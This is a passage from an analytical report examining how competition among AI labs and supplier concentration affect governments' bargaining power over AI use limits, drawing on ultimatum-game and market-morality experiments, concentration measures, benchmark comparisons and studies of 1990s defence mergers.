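The chance that a government finds a willing seller depends on how likely each rival is to accept its terms. The calculation in the previous section held that likelihood constant regardless of the number of rivals. But a lab that would refuse if it were alone may accept once it thinks a competitor will. Economists have studied this question in experiments where volunteers bargain and trade for real money. Some measured how an extra competitor changes the split of a sum. Others measured whether people still avoid harming an outsider when someone else is ready to do it.

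### How one more seller changes the split

Many bargaining experiments use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Responders often refuse low offers, and proposers expect this and offer much more than they would if both players cared only about money. In that case, the responder would accept even the smallest offer, and the proposer would keep almost everything.

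*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared the two-person game with a market in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. In theory, the proposers should offer nearly the whole sum, since each would rather keep a little than nothing. They did so in all four countries. In the two-person game, results departed from theory everywhere and differed from country to country, and players often failed to agree.

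Nine bidders are an extreme case. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) tested smaller numbers in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*. In Zurich, 238 students each played 20 rounds in which proposers offered responders a share of 100 units. Partners were anonymous, and a computer drew new ones every round. In some sessions, one proposer faced one, two or five responders, and if several accepted, the computer picked one of them at random. In others, two proposers competed for one responder. The proposer can stand for a government that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the responders for labs, and a low offer for harsh terms.

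| Players | Rough counterpart | Average accepted offer, all rounds | Average accepted offer, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | One government, one lab | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| One proposer, two responders | One government, two labs | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | One government, five labs | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| Two proposers, one responder | Two customers, one lab | 70.3 | 77.8 |

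By the final round, adding a second responder had cut the accepted offer by more than half, while adding three more had cut it by only another five units. That further drop is statistically significant over the whole session but not in the final round. This suggests that a second qualified lab would strengthen a government's bargaining position far more than a fifth lab would. However, every responder in Zurich could supply exactly the same thing, so a lab with a clearly better model is closer to the position of the lone responder, even if it has several rivals. The two-customer case overstates labs' bargaining power because the responder could accept only one offer, whereas a lab can usually sell to both customers.

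The fall is partly arithmetic, because each added responder raises the chance that someone accepts. Even if 60% of responders would refuse an offer below 10, the chance that all five do so is about 8%. But the responders also became more willing to accept low offers. In the two-person game all of them refused offers below 10, while only 50% to 78% did when they had rivals.

Fischbacher and colleagues traced this second effect to beliefs by asking responders with rivals whether they expected those rivals to accept. Responders who thought all the others would refuse were 37 to 41 percentage points more likely to refuse, depending on which sessions are included. After allowing for these beliefs, the number of rivals had no significant effect on refusals. The researchers favour the explanation that people refuse a low offer to deny the proposer an unfair gain, which is futile if a rival accepts.

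Refusals became rarer with more rivals, contrary to a competing account the experimenters tested, in which people care only about money but make mistakes. Under that account, refusals should become more common, because refusing costs less when someone else would probably have got the deal anyway. The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on the number of rivals, because the experimenters assigned that number but only asked about beliefs. Someone who is about to refuse may simply assume that others feel the same.

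If beliefs do matter this much, what labs hear about each other affects the terms they accept. An official told Axios that other labs were more flexible than Anthropic. Whether or not the official meant this as pressure, it would make those labs less inclined to hold out.

These results come from deals that settle everything at signing. Fischbacher and colleagues note that competition between workers has little effect on wages in experiments where workers choose their effort after accepting the pay. Employers keep paying well because underpaid workers can slack off. A contract for a frontier model is partly similar, because the lab decides how fast to deliver updates and which engineers to assign. A government that uses competition to impose its terms may therefore get grudging service. The lab's discretion protects it less when the government can specify and measure exactly what it wants.

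### Whether a seller drops a scruple

In the best-known experiment on markets and morals, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people earn money in 2013 by agreeing to the killing of a laboratory mouse. About 46% of those who decided alone agreed for €10. When buyers and sellers bargained over the same act in markets, about three quarters of sellers were willing to do it for €10 or less. Prices also fell in the market with many traders. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

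Later experimenters challenged both parts of the evidence. In the original experiment, people who decided alone chose once, while traders faced the choice repeatedly. When the critics let both groups repeat their choices, the difference disappeared, so repeated temptation may explain the apparent effect of markets. The falling prices are also ambiguous, because competing sellers cut their prices even if they mind the killing as much as before. The Zurich players accepted less for the same deal when they had rivals, in a game where the deal harmed nobody outside it.

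*Social Responsibility in Market Interaction* (2015) describes an experiment in which trade reduces donations to a charity. The experiment separates three influences that markets combine: shared responsibility, knowledge of what others do, and the mere label of a market. An AI lab negotiating with a government is exposed to at least the first two, since its managers know roughly what rivals have agreed to and can tell themselves that the responsibility is not theirs alone.

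Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market in which firms could make a cheap product that harmed people outside the trade or a costlier one that reduced the harm. Many Swiss firms and consumers kept choosing the less harmful product, and consumers paid extra for it. Adding competition between sellers did not remove this behaviour. The harmful product was more common when the experimenters ran the market in China, so willingness to avoid harm depended on who was trading.

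This is only somewhat encouraging for use limits, because the consumers shared the firms' moral concern and paid them to act on it. A government that wants "any lawful use" wants such limits removed, so a lab that keeps one has to bear the cost itself or recover it from other customers.

The replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", is the idea that matters most for AI suppliers. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2017) tested it by comparing selfish choices that another participant could make instead with choices that nobody else could make. In this working paper, participants did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act. When there was no norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version, under the same title (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), makes a weaker claim,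 that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

Another experiment found norms to be weaker protection. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports that Ziegler and colleagues saw moral values erode completely in an experimental market where traders could replace one another. The traders agreed with a norm against using the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway, but did not follow it.

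Danzer and Holzmann had 2,414 Germans choose between cheap, high-emission products and more expensive, cleaner ones, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. One group also read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. A lottery made some choices real, so picking the flight could earn a participant €25 and picking the train could fund a 156 kg cut in carbon emissions. In preliminary results, reading the extra sentence led participants to choose more selfishly, especially on travel and clothing, and to believe that more people choose selfishly. The participants were shoppers rather than sellers, and the sums were small, but the result suggests one way to reconcile the earlier findings. A clear norm may block the excuse at first, but people who keep hearing the excuse may come to think that fewer others follow the norm.

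Being replaceable can also increase harm without changing anyone's morals. In an experiment by Holzmann (2026), another consumer could step in when a participant chose not to consume. Total harm rose, apparently because others did step in, not because participants expected them to. Participants then voted on a carbon price that would have bound everybody. Being replaceable reduced support for it by five percentage points when the revenue went to the general state budget, and did not reduce support under the other two uses of the money. One might have expected support to rise, since people whose own restraint achieves little have more reason to want a rule that binds everybody.

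### Why money moves and scruples partly survive

A responder who refuses 10 units out of 100 wants to stop the proposer from profiting unfairly, and a single willing rival defeats that purpose. A willing rival also makes it futile to refuse to harm an outsider if the aim is to prevent the harm, but makes no difference to someone who objects to causing it themselves. Clear norms against an act probably encourage that personal objection, which would explain why, when a norm existed, Bartling and Özdemir's participants resisted the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

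By this reasoning, labs would defend a use limit more firmly when it expresses a widely shared norm. Of Anthropic's two exceptions, the one on mass surveillance of Americans better fits that description, since Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons rested mainly on the unreliability of today's models. OpenAI also obtained firmer language on surveillance than on weapons, which is consistent with this reasoning, although the politics of the two issues differ in other ways.

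Scruples that survive competition are not enough on their own to preserve a use limit. In the Swiss market, people who wanted the harmful product could still buy it. A lab that behaves like the most principled participants in these experiments can therefore still lose the sale.

### From students to AI companies

The Zurich players divided about one dollar per person in each round. Fischbacher and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, fairness still affected behaviour when the stakes were considerably higher. But managers of a large company also answer to investors for the money they turn down. The money Anthropic turned down was a small part of its business.

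Players in Zurich never knowingly met the same person twice, so they could not build a reputation or take revenge. The effect of competition still grew with experience, and with two responders, accepted offers kept falling over the last ten rounds. If governments and labs learn in the same way, later AI contracts may face more pressure than early ones. But the same few labs deal with the same government for years, so they have a chance to hold a limit jointly, which the students did not have.

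Public discussion probably encourages sellers to act on their scruples. Bartling, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that discussing how people ought to behave in a market can strongly affect how they behave, but that broad participation may be critical. Outsiders can join only part of the debate about AI contracts, because they see few of the terms and the most sensitive uses are classified. Competition may also affect whom people blame. *Delegating Responsibility to the Market* contrasts surveys in which many people thought market conditions an unfair basis for an outcome with the argument that competition is a fair procedure. If the public accepts that argument, a lab that gives in on safety terms can point to its rivals and lose less of its reputation.

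A student in a laboratory experiment decides alone, but an AI lab must also consider that its engineers may resign. Over time, engineers who object to the government's terms may move to labs that refuse those terms, leaving behind colleagues who object less. The refusing labs would then become firmer and the willing labs more willing, and the government would still have a seller. None of the experiments included employees, so this is a conjecture.

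Buyers in these experiments also could not punish a seller beyond withholding the deal. A responder who refused an offer lost that round's money and started the next round on equal terms, whereas Anthropic lost the contract and was then designated a supply-chain risk. The experiments therefore probably make refusing look easier than it is for a company that sells to a state.

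## How many suppliers a government can choose from

The Zurich experiment suggests that a buyer gains most from its second qualified seller and little from its fifth. Whether a government has a second seller of frontier AI depends on what counts as a seller. Measures published in 2026 range from the equivalent of twenty equal competitors to the equivalent of fewer than two.

### Four counts of the same market

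Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure concentration in the layers of the AI supply chain, from refined minerals to finished models. The method omits the squared shares of small firms that a source groups together, so each index is, if anything, slightly too low. Dividing 10,000 by an index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, which makes the results easier to compare.

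| What Akimitsu counted | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026, by provider | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure sales in 2025, by firm | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier models released up to July 2026, by developer's country | about 5,539 | 1.8 |

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. All three indexes calculated by firm are below 1,800, even the one for cloud computing, where three firms hold 63% of the market. The index calculated by country is three times the threshold.

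The country figure is the least reliable of the four. It covers only 23 models, and Akimitsu marks it as provisional. The index would be 5,539 if one country made 16 of the models, another made six and a third made one. It would fall to about 5,200 if the second country had made one of those 16 instead. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of about 4,040. Two countries dominate on either figure, but the apparent jump in 2026 may not last.

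The usage figure has a different weakness. It covers only traffic through OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. No provider had as much as a fifth of that traffic, and Chinese models had about two thirds. The figure excludes customers that contract directly with a lab, and a developer who picks a model for each request does not need it to run on a secret network.

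A count of releases is an even worse guide to what a defence ministry could buy, because it gives every model the same weight. A lab that releases its best model along with two small, cheap versions counts three times, and a lab with one weak model still counts once. The year's total also includes models that newer ones overtook within months. Lists of developers have the same problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* starts its search from 36 major providers, including Midjourney, which is known for generating images.

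Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative only if it counts the suppliers a buyer could easily switch to and leaves out the rest. For a defence ministry, that group is much smaller than the whole model market, because a replacement has to be good enough, come from an acceptable country, be approved for classified networks and work with the ministry's existing systems.

### Labs with a good enough model

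The number of labs near the top changes from month to month. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found in July that six labs had a model scoring above 50 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Early in June only two did. The three best models came from three different labs and were within three points of each other.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, with most of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Anthropic and OpenAI then had the five best models, with a top score of 58, and Google's best came next at 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor, or about 62. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Artificial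 Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A ministry willing to accept a model up to five points behind the best would have had two labs to choose from in late October and three in mid-November.

The top two models are three points apart, which is small compared with what a buyer can gain by spending more on the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A ministry that loses access to the best model may notice little difference on general work if it pays to run the second best at full effort.

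The choice is also wider for a ministry that buys task by task. Six models from five companies led at least one of the nine tests in October's index. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was outside the overall top five but led one of the office-work tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led one of the coding tests.

An index score can't be converted directly into *d*, the amount by which one lab's model is worth more to the government than a rival's. The tests cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge, but a military buyer also cares about targeting and intelligence analysis, where a lab may have a much larger lead than its index score suggests.

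### Models a government can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The licence for an open-weight model may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see or block what a government does with it on a classified machine, and cannot switch it off. A government with a good open-weight model therefore has an outside option in bargaining that no lab can take away.

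In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the open-weight option trails closed models. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that a lab may reach a score privately before it releases anything, so these lags understate the distance to the labs' own best work.

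Other measures give longer or shorter lags depending on the tests. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for cyber skills, which a defence ministry would care about more than most buyers. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one went from three points to 12, although the models had not changed. The gap was widest on science and on expert-level questions.

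The Pentagon is very unlikely to put a Chinese model on its secret networks, so its realistic fallback is Ergo. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo scored 65, against 85 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81 for GPT-6 Astra. It beat the previous generation of closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was within four points of the leader on the July index. Amazon has an interest in the result, but it also published tests on which Ergo did badly, such as a science benchmark where Ergo scored 21 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.

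An American government that fell out with every closed lab could therefore still run a model roughly as good as the best of six months earlier. That may be enough for summarising documents, but it is less adequate for a military that compares itself with its adversaries, because any of them can download Kimi, which is about three months ahead of Ergo on Raschka's measure.

Other governments face a harder choice because the three leading closed labs are all American. Only 17 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample came from outside China and the United States. Mistral Large 4, from the best-known French developer, scored 39 on Amazon's private tasks, less than half of Claude Opus 5.5's score. A European ministry that wants to avoid depending on either country would give up far more quality than the Pentagon did by leaving Anthropic.

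### Labs already inside the classified systems

The Pentagon has even fewer suppliers to choose from for classified work, because they need approval. Of the three labs that were within five points of each other in November, OpenAI and Google are among the eight companies that signed classified agreements with the Pentagon in May, and Anthropic is excluded as a supply-chain risk. SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, is a plausible third supplier, since Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July when the leader had 60. But for the most demanding work, the Pentagon probably has only two suppliers. If they shared that work equally, the index for that market would be 5,000, about ten times Akimitsu's figure for developers.

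In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach (2026) argues that competitors cannot join this list quickly, because a security clearance takes 243 days on average and classified work requires separate hiring, facilities and security procedures. Dubach adds that once a model is embedded in classified systems, the cost of switching becomes "close to prohibitive".

The Pentagon's move away from Claude is a fair test of both claims, and neither held up well. A new employee who applied for a clearance on 27 February, the day of the break, would on average have received it in late October. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work, so the replacement labs must have relied on people who already had clearances, whether their own staff, government employees or contractors. The switch was slow and disruptive enough to matter in a crisis, but an organisation under orders managed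 it in well under a year. However, Claude had not been in place for long, and a model that has spent five years inside military software would be harder to remove.

The models changed, but the software around them stayed the same. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, which runs through 2029, grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. A lab whose model is one interchangeable part of Maven has little leverage when it asks for a limit on use. Palantir controls how the parts fit together, so it may end up with more bargaining power than any of the labs.

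Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several nominally separate models may also depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. One company supplies about 86% of specialised AI chips, according to Akimitsu. This shared dependence affects use limits only if a cloud or chip company sets its own conditions. It matters more for continued availability, which the government now demands by contract, because one supplier's failure could stop several models at once.

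### Will there be fewer labs?

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra made the best-known case that there will be few suppliers. In Akimitsu's summary, they show that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent give the market for large general-purpose models a built-in tendency towards concentration. An economy of scale means that a larger producer has lower average costs. If a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 per task to run, a lab that sells ten billion tasks breaks even at $1.50 each, while a lab that sells one billion needs $6. Marciniak adds a feedback loop, in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more computing power.

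Few companies could match Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus for investors. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. If the plan works, a small lead could grow by itself.

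Model scores offer evidence that AI is not a monopoly. In 2026 the lead changed hands or narrowed within weeks, Google fell eight points behind and then recovered, and Amazon released a competitive open-weight model in December. The newsletter Interconnects counts only "4 substantive providers" of closed models but describes competition among open ones as brutal. High fixed costs limit how many labs can stay near the top, but so far they have not determined which ones do.

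For a government, the more immediate danger is a temporary monopoly like the one Anthropic had on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. That monopoly arose because the other labs had not finished the approvals and installation, and it had little to do with economies of scale. A ministry can fix this kind of monopoly with a few months' work. It could do much less about a lab whose lead grew with every model, and the past year's turnover would then be a poor guide to the next year.

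### How much the labs need the government

Suppliers also depend on the government for revenue. Dubach puts the government's share of revenue at 92.5% for the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, 53.7% for Palantir, 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic. Lockheed and Palantir publish audited accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when he wrote, so their percentages are much less certain, but the order of magnitude fits other evidence. For example, the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon contract was about 1.4% of the roughly $14 billion a year the company was then earning.

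A company that gets 90% of its income from the government cannot credibly refuse the government's demands, but a frontier lab can, however many competitors it has.

Dubach expects this freedom to fade. He argues that defence contracts attract labs that lose money because they offer stable income over several years. Winning them requires cleared staff and a separate organisation, which then has to be kept busy. The company adapts its culture to its customer, and its ethical limits become, in his words, "less audible". The incentive to adapt has grown, as the Pentagon's request for AI and autonomous systems rose from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion in a single budget cycle. Dubach sees signs that labs are already adapting in Google's removal of its ban on weapons work in February 2025, Meta's decision in 2024 to open its Llama models to defence contractors, and OpenAI's retreat from publishing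 its research.

These examples are weak evidence for the mechanism. Google dropped its ban five months before the Pentagon's July 2025 awards, when defence AI brought in very little, so expected revenue could have influenced the decision, but existing dependence could not. OpenAI had begun withholding research by 2019, and ordinary commercial rivalry explains that at least as well. The government share of Palantir's revenue has fallen from 58.2% in 2021 as its commercial sales grew, so dependence can also shrink. Anthropic, the one lab that refused, was the first of the four on classified networks and so should have been exposed to these pressures the longest.

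This is also unlikely to change quickly. Anthropic at its February size would have needed about $7.7 billion a year from the government to reach even the 35.8% of revenue that the aircraft maker Boeing gets from defence. That is more than half of the Pentagon's request for AI and autonomy, most of which will go to other companies. The share would be even harder to reach if Anthropic's commercial sales kept growing.

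Dubach's premise that the labs need the money no longer fits Anthropic well. He wrote that neither it nor OpenAI had a clear path to profit before 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion in hand. Its holdings are nearly ten times the Pentagon's entire AI request. The premise fits OpenAI better, since by Dubach's estimate it burned through about $8 billion in 2025.

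His argument may still hold for parts of a company. A lab that gets 5% of its revenue from government can have a defence division that gets all of its revenue there, and that division's managers will argue for accepting the customer's terms. OpenAI has a former director of the National Security Agency on its board and has advertised for defence sales staff with top-secret clearances. People who want to do defence work will also tend to join the labs that do it, and those labs would then drop their limits more easily even if the money changed nobody's mind. Revenue figures could not show whether a lab dropped its limits because of the money or because of who joined.

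The revenue share also leaves out some of what a government can take from a lab. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) describes Anthropic's warning to investors that official hostility could drive away other customers. Prospectuses routinely warn about policy changes, so this warning is little evidence of how likely the loss is. But the supply-chain risk designation already affects a lab's business with other customers, so a lab can have far more to lose than a 2% revenue share suggests.

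### Buyers without the Pentagon's options

Most public bodies have far less choice than a defence ministry. Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff about AI in British local government for *Fault Lines* (2026). Participants described a market with almost no alternatives. One said that very few specialist companies supply councils, and that they add their own proprietary AI to the software and charge extra for it. Another said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers might not act on councils' requests in good time.

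OpenRouter's many providers are of little use to such a council. The council keeps its records on children and social care in a specialist company's software, and that company decides which model to connect. Staff know the software and its security rules, and moving the records elsewhere would cost more than a better model is worth. To use an open-weight model, the Pentagon's last resort, the council would need people who can run it. Only 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in data or technology, compared with 6% across the British public sector.

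Assurance terms are the hardest for councils to secure. The interviewees had no shared vocabulary for error rates or for the level of testing to expect, and councils rarely discussed either. Such a council would struggle to write a testing requirement even for a supplier willing to accept one. Suppliers' use limits, by contrast, apply automatically because small customers get the standard terms. Some council staff use AI without any contract. One participant reported that over a thousand users a month reached ChatGPT from the council's network, and others described colleagues who used it secretly and pasted in confidential case notes.

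Lyu and colleagues had only seventeen participants, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, so their study cannot show how common these problems are. The complaints also concern Microsoft and makers of council software more than the frontier labs. But the imbalance the study describes follows from the buyers' size and skills, so better models alone are unlikely to remove it.

The participants' remedies mostly involve buying or building together. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, coordinates joint trials and offers a checklist to use before buying AI. Some councils have built their own tools, and one participant said that those working with universities were moving fastest. Others suggested a nationally owned model, though they worried about its cost and whether the public would trust a government's AI. Joint purchasing looks the most practical of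 these, because one competent team could write testing requirements for councils that could not write their own.

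## What defence mergers did to prices and contracts

The Pentagon added AI suppliers in 2026, but in the 1990s it lost weapons suppliers as its largest contractors merged. Economists have used records of millions of purchases from that period to measure how prices, bidding and contract types change when a government has fewer suppliers. Their results are only indirect evidence about limits on how the government may use AI.

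### The Last Supper and the mergers

American defence spending peaked in 1985 and fell as the Cold War ended. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) describes a 1993 dinner that became a symbol of the mergers that followed. The defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders. Perry showed them a graph of how many more companies there were than the budget could support, and encouraged them to merge. He did not tell anyone whom to buy, but he said the Pentagon would reimburse some restructuring costs. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper. The reimbursements became known as "payoffs for layoffs" because the mergers cost jobs.

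Northrop then bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman announced a merger that July, but the Justice Department opposed it with the Pentagon's support, and the companies abandoned it a year later. The reimbursements also ended in 1998, according to *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions* (Greenfield and Brady, 2008).

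The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract dollars rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. Only the very top of the industry became more concentrated. Greenfield and Brady found that the combined share of the 50 largest contractors fell for much of the decade.

### Isolating the effect of the mergers

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, studied 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001, each worth at least $25,000. An action is any step that creates or changes a contract. They sorted the actions into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles, fuels and medical services, and calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each market in each year.

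Simply comparing bidding in more and less concentrated markets would give a misleading estimate of concentration's effect. If one firm develops a much better product, officials may buy from it without competitive bidding. Concentration and uncompetitive awards then rise together, although neither caused the other. Uncompetitive awards may also affect concentration, by attracting new firms to a market and so lowering it.

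Carril and Duggan therefore used only the part of the change in concentration that the four mergers would have caused by themselves. Under the 2*ab* formula, the same merger raises concentration a lot where both firms had large shares and hardly at all where one had a tiny share. The table applies the formula to Lockheed and Martin Marietta, using their shares in the three years before they merged.

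| Product market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Predicted rise in the index | Actual rise a year after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | 1 | about 60 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 210 | about 400 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 189 | about 300 |

If mergers change how the Pentagon buys, the change should be larger for missiles and research than for weapons. This comparison controls for anything that affected every market equally in a given year, such as a budget cut.

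### Fewer bids and more cost-plus contracts

Suppose a company agrees to build a radar for $100 million and the work ends up costing $120 million. The company loses $20 million if the contract is fixed-price, but if it is cost-plus, the government reimburses the full $120 million and adds a fee of perhaps $8 million. Federal rules typically favour fixed prices, which give contractors a strong reason to control costs. Cost-plus contracts suit work whose cost is hard to predict, such as developing a new weapon.

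Carril and Duggan express their results as the effect of a merger between two firms that each hold 10% of a market, which adds 200 points to the index. Such a merger raised the share of dollars that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 6.8 percentage points from an average of 42%. It raised the share going to cost-plus contracts by 5.1 points from an average of 15.1%.

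The blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman can be used to test whether the completed mergers caused these changes. Firms might choose to merge in markets where they expect competition to decline anyway. If so, uncompetitive awards should also have increased in the markets that Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman shared. They did not. Carril and Duggan also invented many random mergers between large contractors and estimated their effects. The invented mergers produced a result as strong as the real one 4% of the time for competition and 7.6% of the time for contract type, so the evidence on contract type is weaker.

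In *Appendix for “The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement”* (2020), Carril and Duggan also allowed for the possibility that each market was continuing its trend from before the mergers. This cut the estimated effect on competition by about 40%, to roughly four points for the same merger, though it remained clearly significant. The estimated effect on fixed-price contracts shrank by about 14%.

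The mergers made some markets less competitive than they would otherwise have been. These figures compare markets with one another, so they don't mean that competition declined across all Pentagon contracting. The Pentagon opened 70.5% of its contract actions to competition in 1990 and 77.4% in 2000.

### Why costs did not visibly rise

Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers led the Pentagon to pay more, even though officials regard uncompetitive and cost-plus contracts as wasteful. Their contract data did not include quantities, so they relied on three indirect tests instead of calculating the price of a missile or a ship.

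After a merger between two firms with 10% market shares, total spending in the market was estimated to be about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been, although this result is only weakly significant. The drop in spending does not show that prices fell, because a government that faces higher prices may buy less.

They also counted contract changes and terminations, which usually cost money. Both became rarer in the markets that the mergers affected most. But a government may also terminate fewer contracts because it has no other supplier, so this result is compatible with a loss of bargaining power.

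The third test used reports to Congress on 194 major weapons programmes, 118 of them run by firms that took part in the mergers. After a merger, a programme's total cost was 1% to 2% higher than that of comparable programmes, a difference that is not statistically significant, though the margin of error includes a rise of about 12%. Many of these programmes already had a contractor when the merger happened, so the competition to run them was over. A merger seems more likely to raise the price of the next fighter than of one already in production, and this test is poorly suited to detecting price rises on future programmes.

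If costs did stay flat, the reason matters for AI. Carril and Duggan favour buyer power as the explanation. The government is the main or only customer in many of these markets, and it accounts for about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue. (Dubach's figure of 92.5% may also count foreign governments.) The government also buys from the same firms year after year, so a contractor that overcharges risks losing future contracts.

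The mergers may also have made the firms more efficient. Greenfield and Brady give an example in which two shipyards build four ships each at $2.2 billion a ship, while one yard building all eight would bring the cost down to $2 billion a ship. Merging the yards would save $1.6 billion, and the owner could keep part of it as extra profit without the government paying more than before.

The mergers may also have lowered quality. Carril and Duggan note that a contractor facing weaker competition might cut back on field testing instead of raising its price, and they had no systematic performance data to rule this out. This may be the most important gap for AI, since assurance terms are meant to secure testing. Audits of individual suppliers are better evidence on quality.

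Carril and Duggan did not test the buyer-power explanation directly. A test could compare missiles, which only governments buy, with fuel. If buyer power held prices down, mergers should have raised prices more for products like fuel, where the government is one customer among many.

The results also bear on the theory that bargaining power changes the price of a contract but not its other terms. In these data, the terms changed but the price did not visibly move. Cost-plus contracts shift the risk of overruns from the company to the government, and Carril and Duggan suggest that merged contractors may have had the bargaining power to demand this. Officials may also have preferred to pay the actual cost because, with only one bidder, they had no rival offer to show what a fair fixed price would be. If contractors did demand the change, it would be evidence that concentrated suppliers can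 get better non-price terms from a powerful buyer. AI labs might then also be able to limit how a government uses their models, or resist its requests to test them.

The shift to cost-plus contracts moved risk to the government, but it may also have given the government more information for oversight. A government that reimburses costs has to see the contractor's accounts.

### What other studies found

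Earlier research on weapons costs found similar results, but its evidence is weaker. Hensel (2010), in *Can Industry Consolidation Lead to Greater Efficiencies?*, examined the total and per-unit costs of weapons systems before and after the mergers. Carril and Duggan used the same programme data but added a comparison group of programmes whose contractors had not merged. Without that group, it is hard to tell whether a weapon became cheaper because its maker merged or because the maker had learned to build it more efficiently.

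Hoff's thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, *Analysis of defense industry consolidation effects on program acquisition costs* (2007), covered major programmes in thirteen defence sectors. It found savings after some mergers and, in many cases, no significant change in costs. When costs changed significantly, they fell more often than they rose. Together with Carril and Duggan's results, this makes a large general rise in weapons costs unlikely, at least in the first few years after the mergers.

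Research on a later period is less reassuring. Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018), in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies Within Industrial Sectors*, analysed a sample of a million defence contracts and orders that began between 2007 and 2015. In more concentrated industries, officials were more likely to raise a contract's cost ceiling and less likely to terminate the contract. The finding on terminations matches Carril and Duggan's. Hunter and colleagues also found fewer terminations where there had been less competition. They suggest that a government may be locked in to its vendor, because termination is more appealing when another vendor is "in the wings". The higher ceilings suggest that concentrated industries were not simply more efficient, so lock-in looks like the better explanation for the rarer terminations.

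These results are correlations, and Hunter and colleagues had no event like the mergers that would let them isolate cause and effect. They also estimate that the link between concentration and higher ceilings weakens as contracts get larger and disappears at around $380,000, far below the $200 million ceiling on each lab's 2025 award.

Greenfield and Brady, who call their results preliminary, found that the Pentagon competitively awarded 60.7% of the contract dollars going to its four largest contractors in 1989, 53.8% in 1994 and 48.4% in 2004. More than half of that decline came before three of the four big mergers, so consolidation cannot be the whole explanation.

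### Did the Pentagon cause the mergers?

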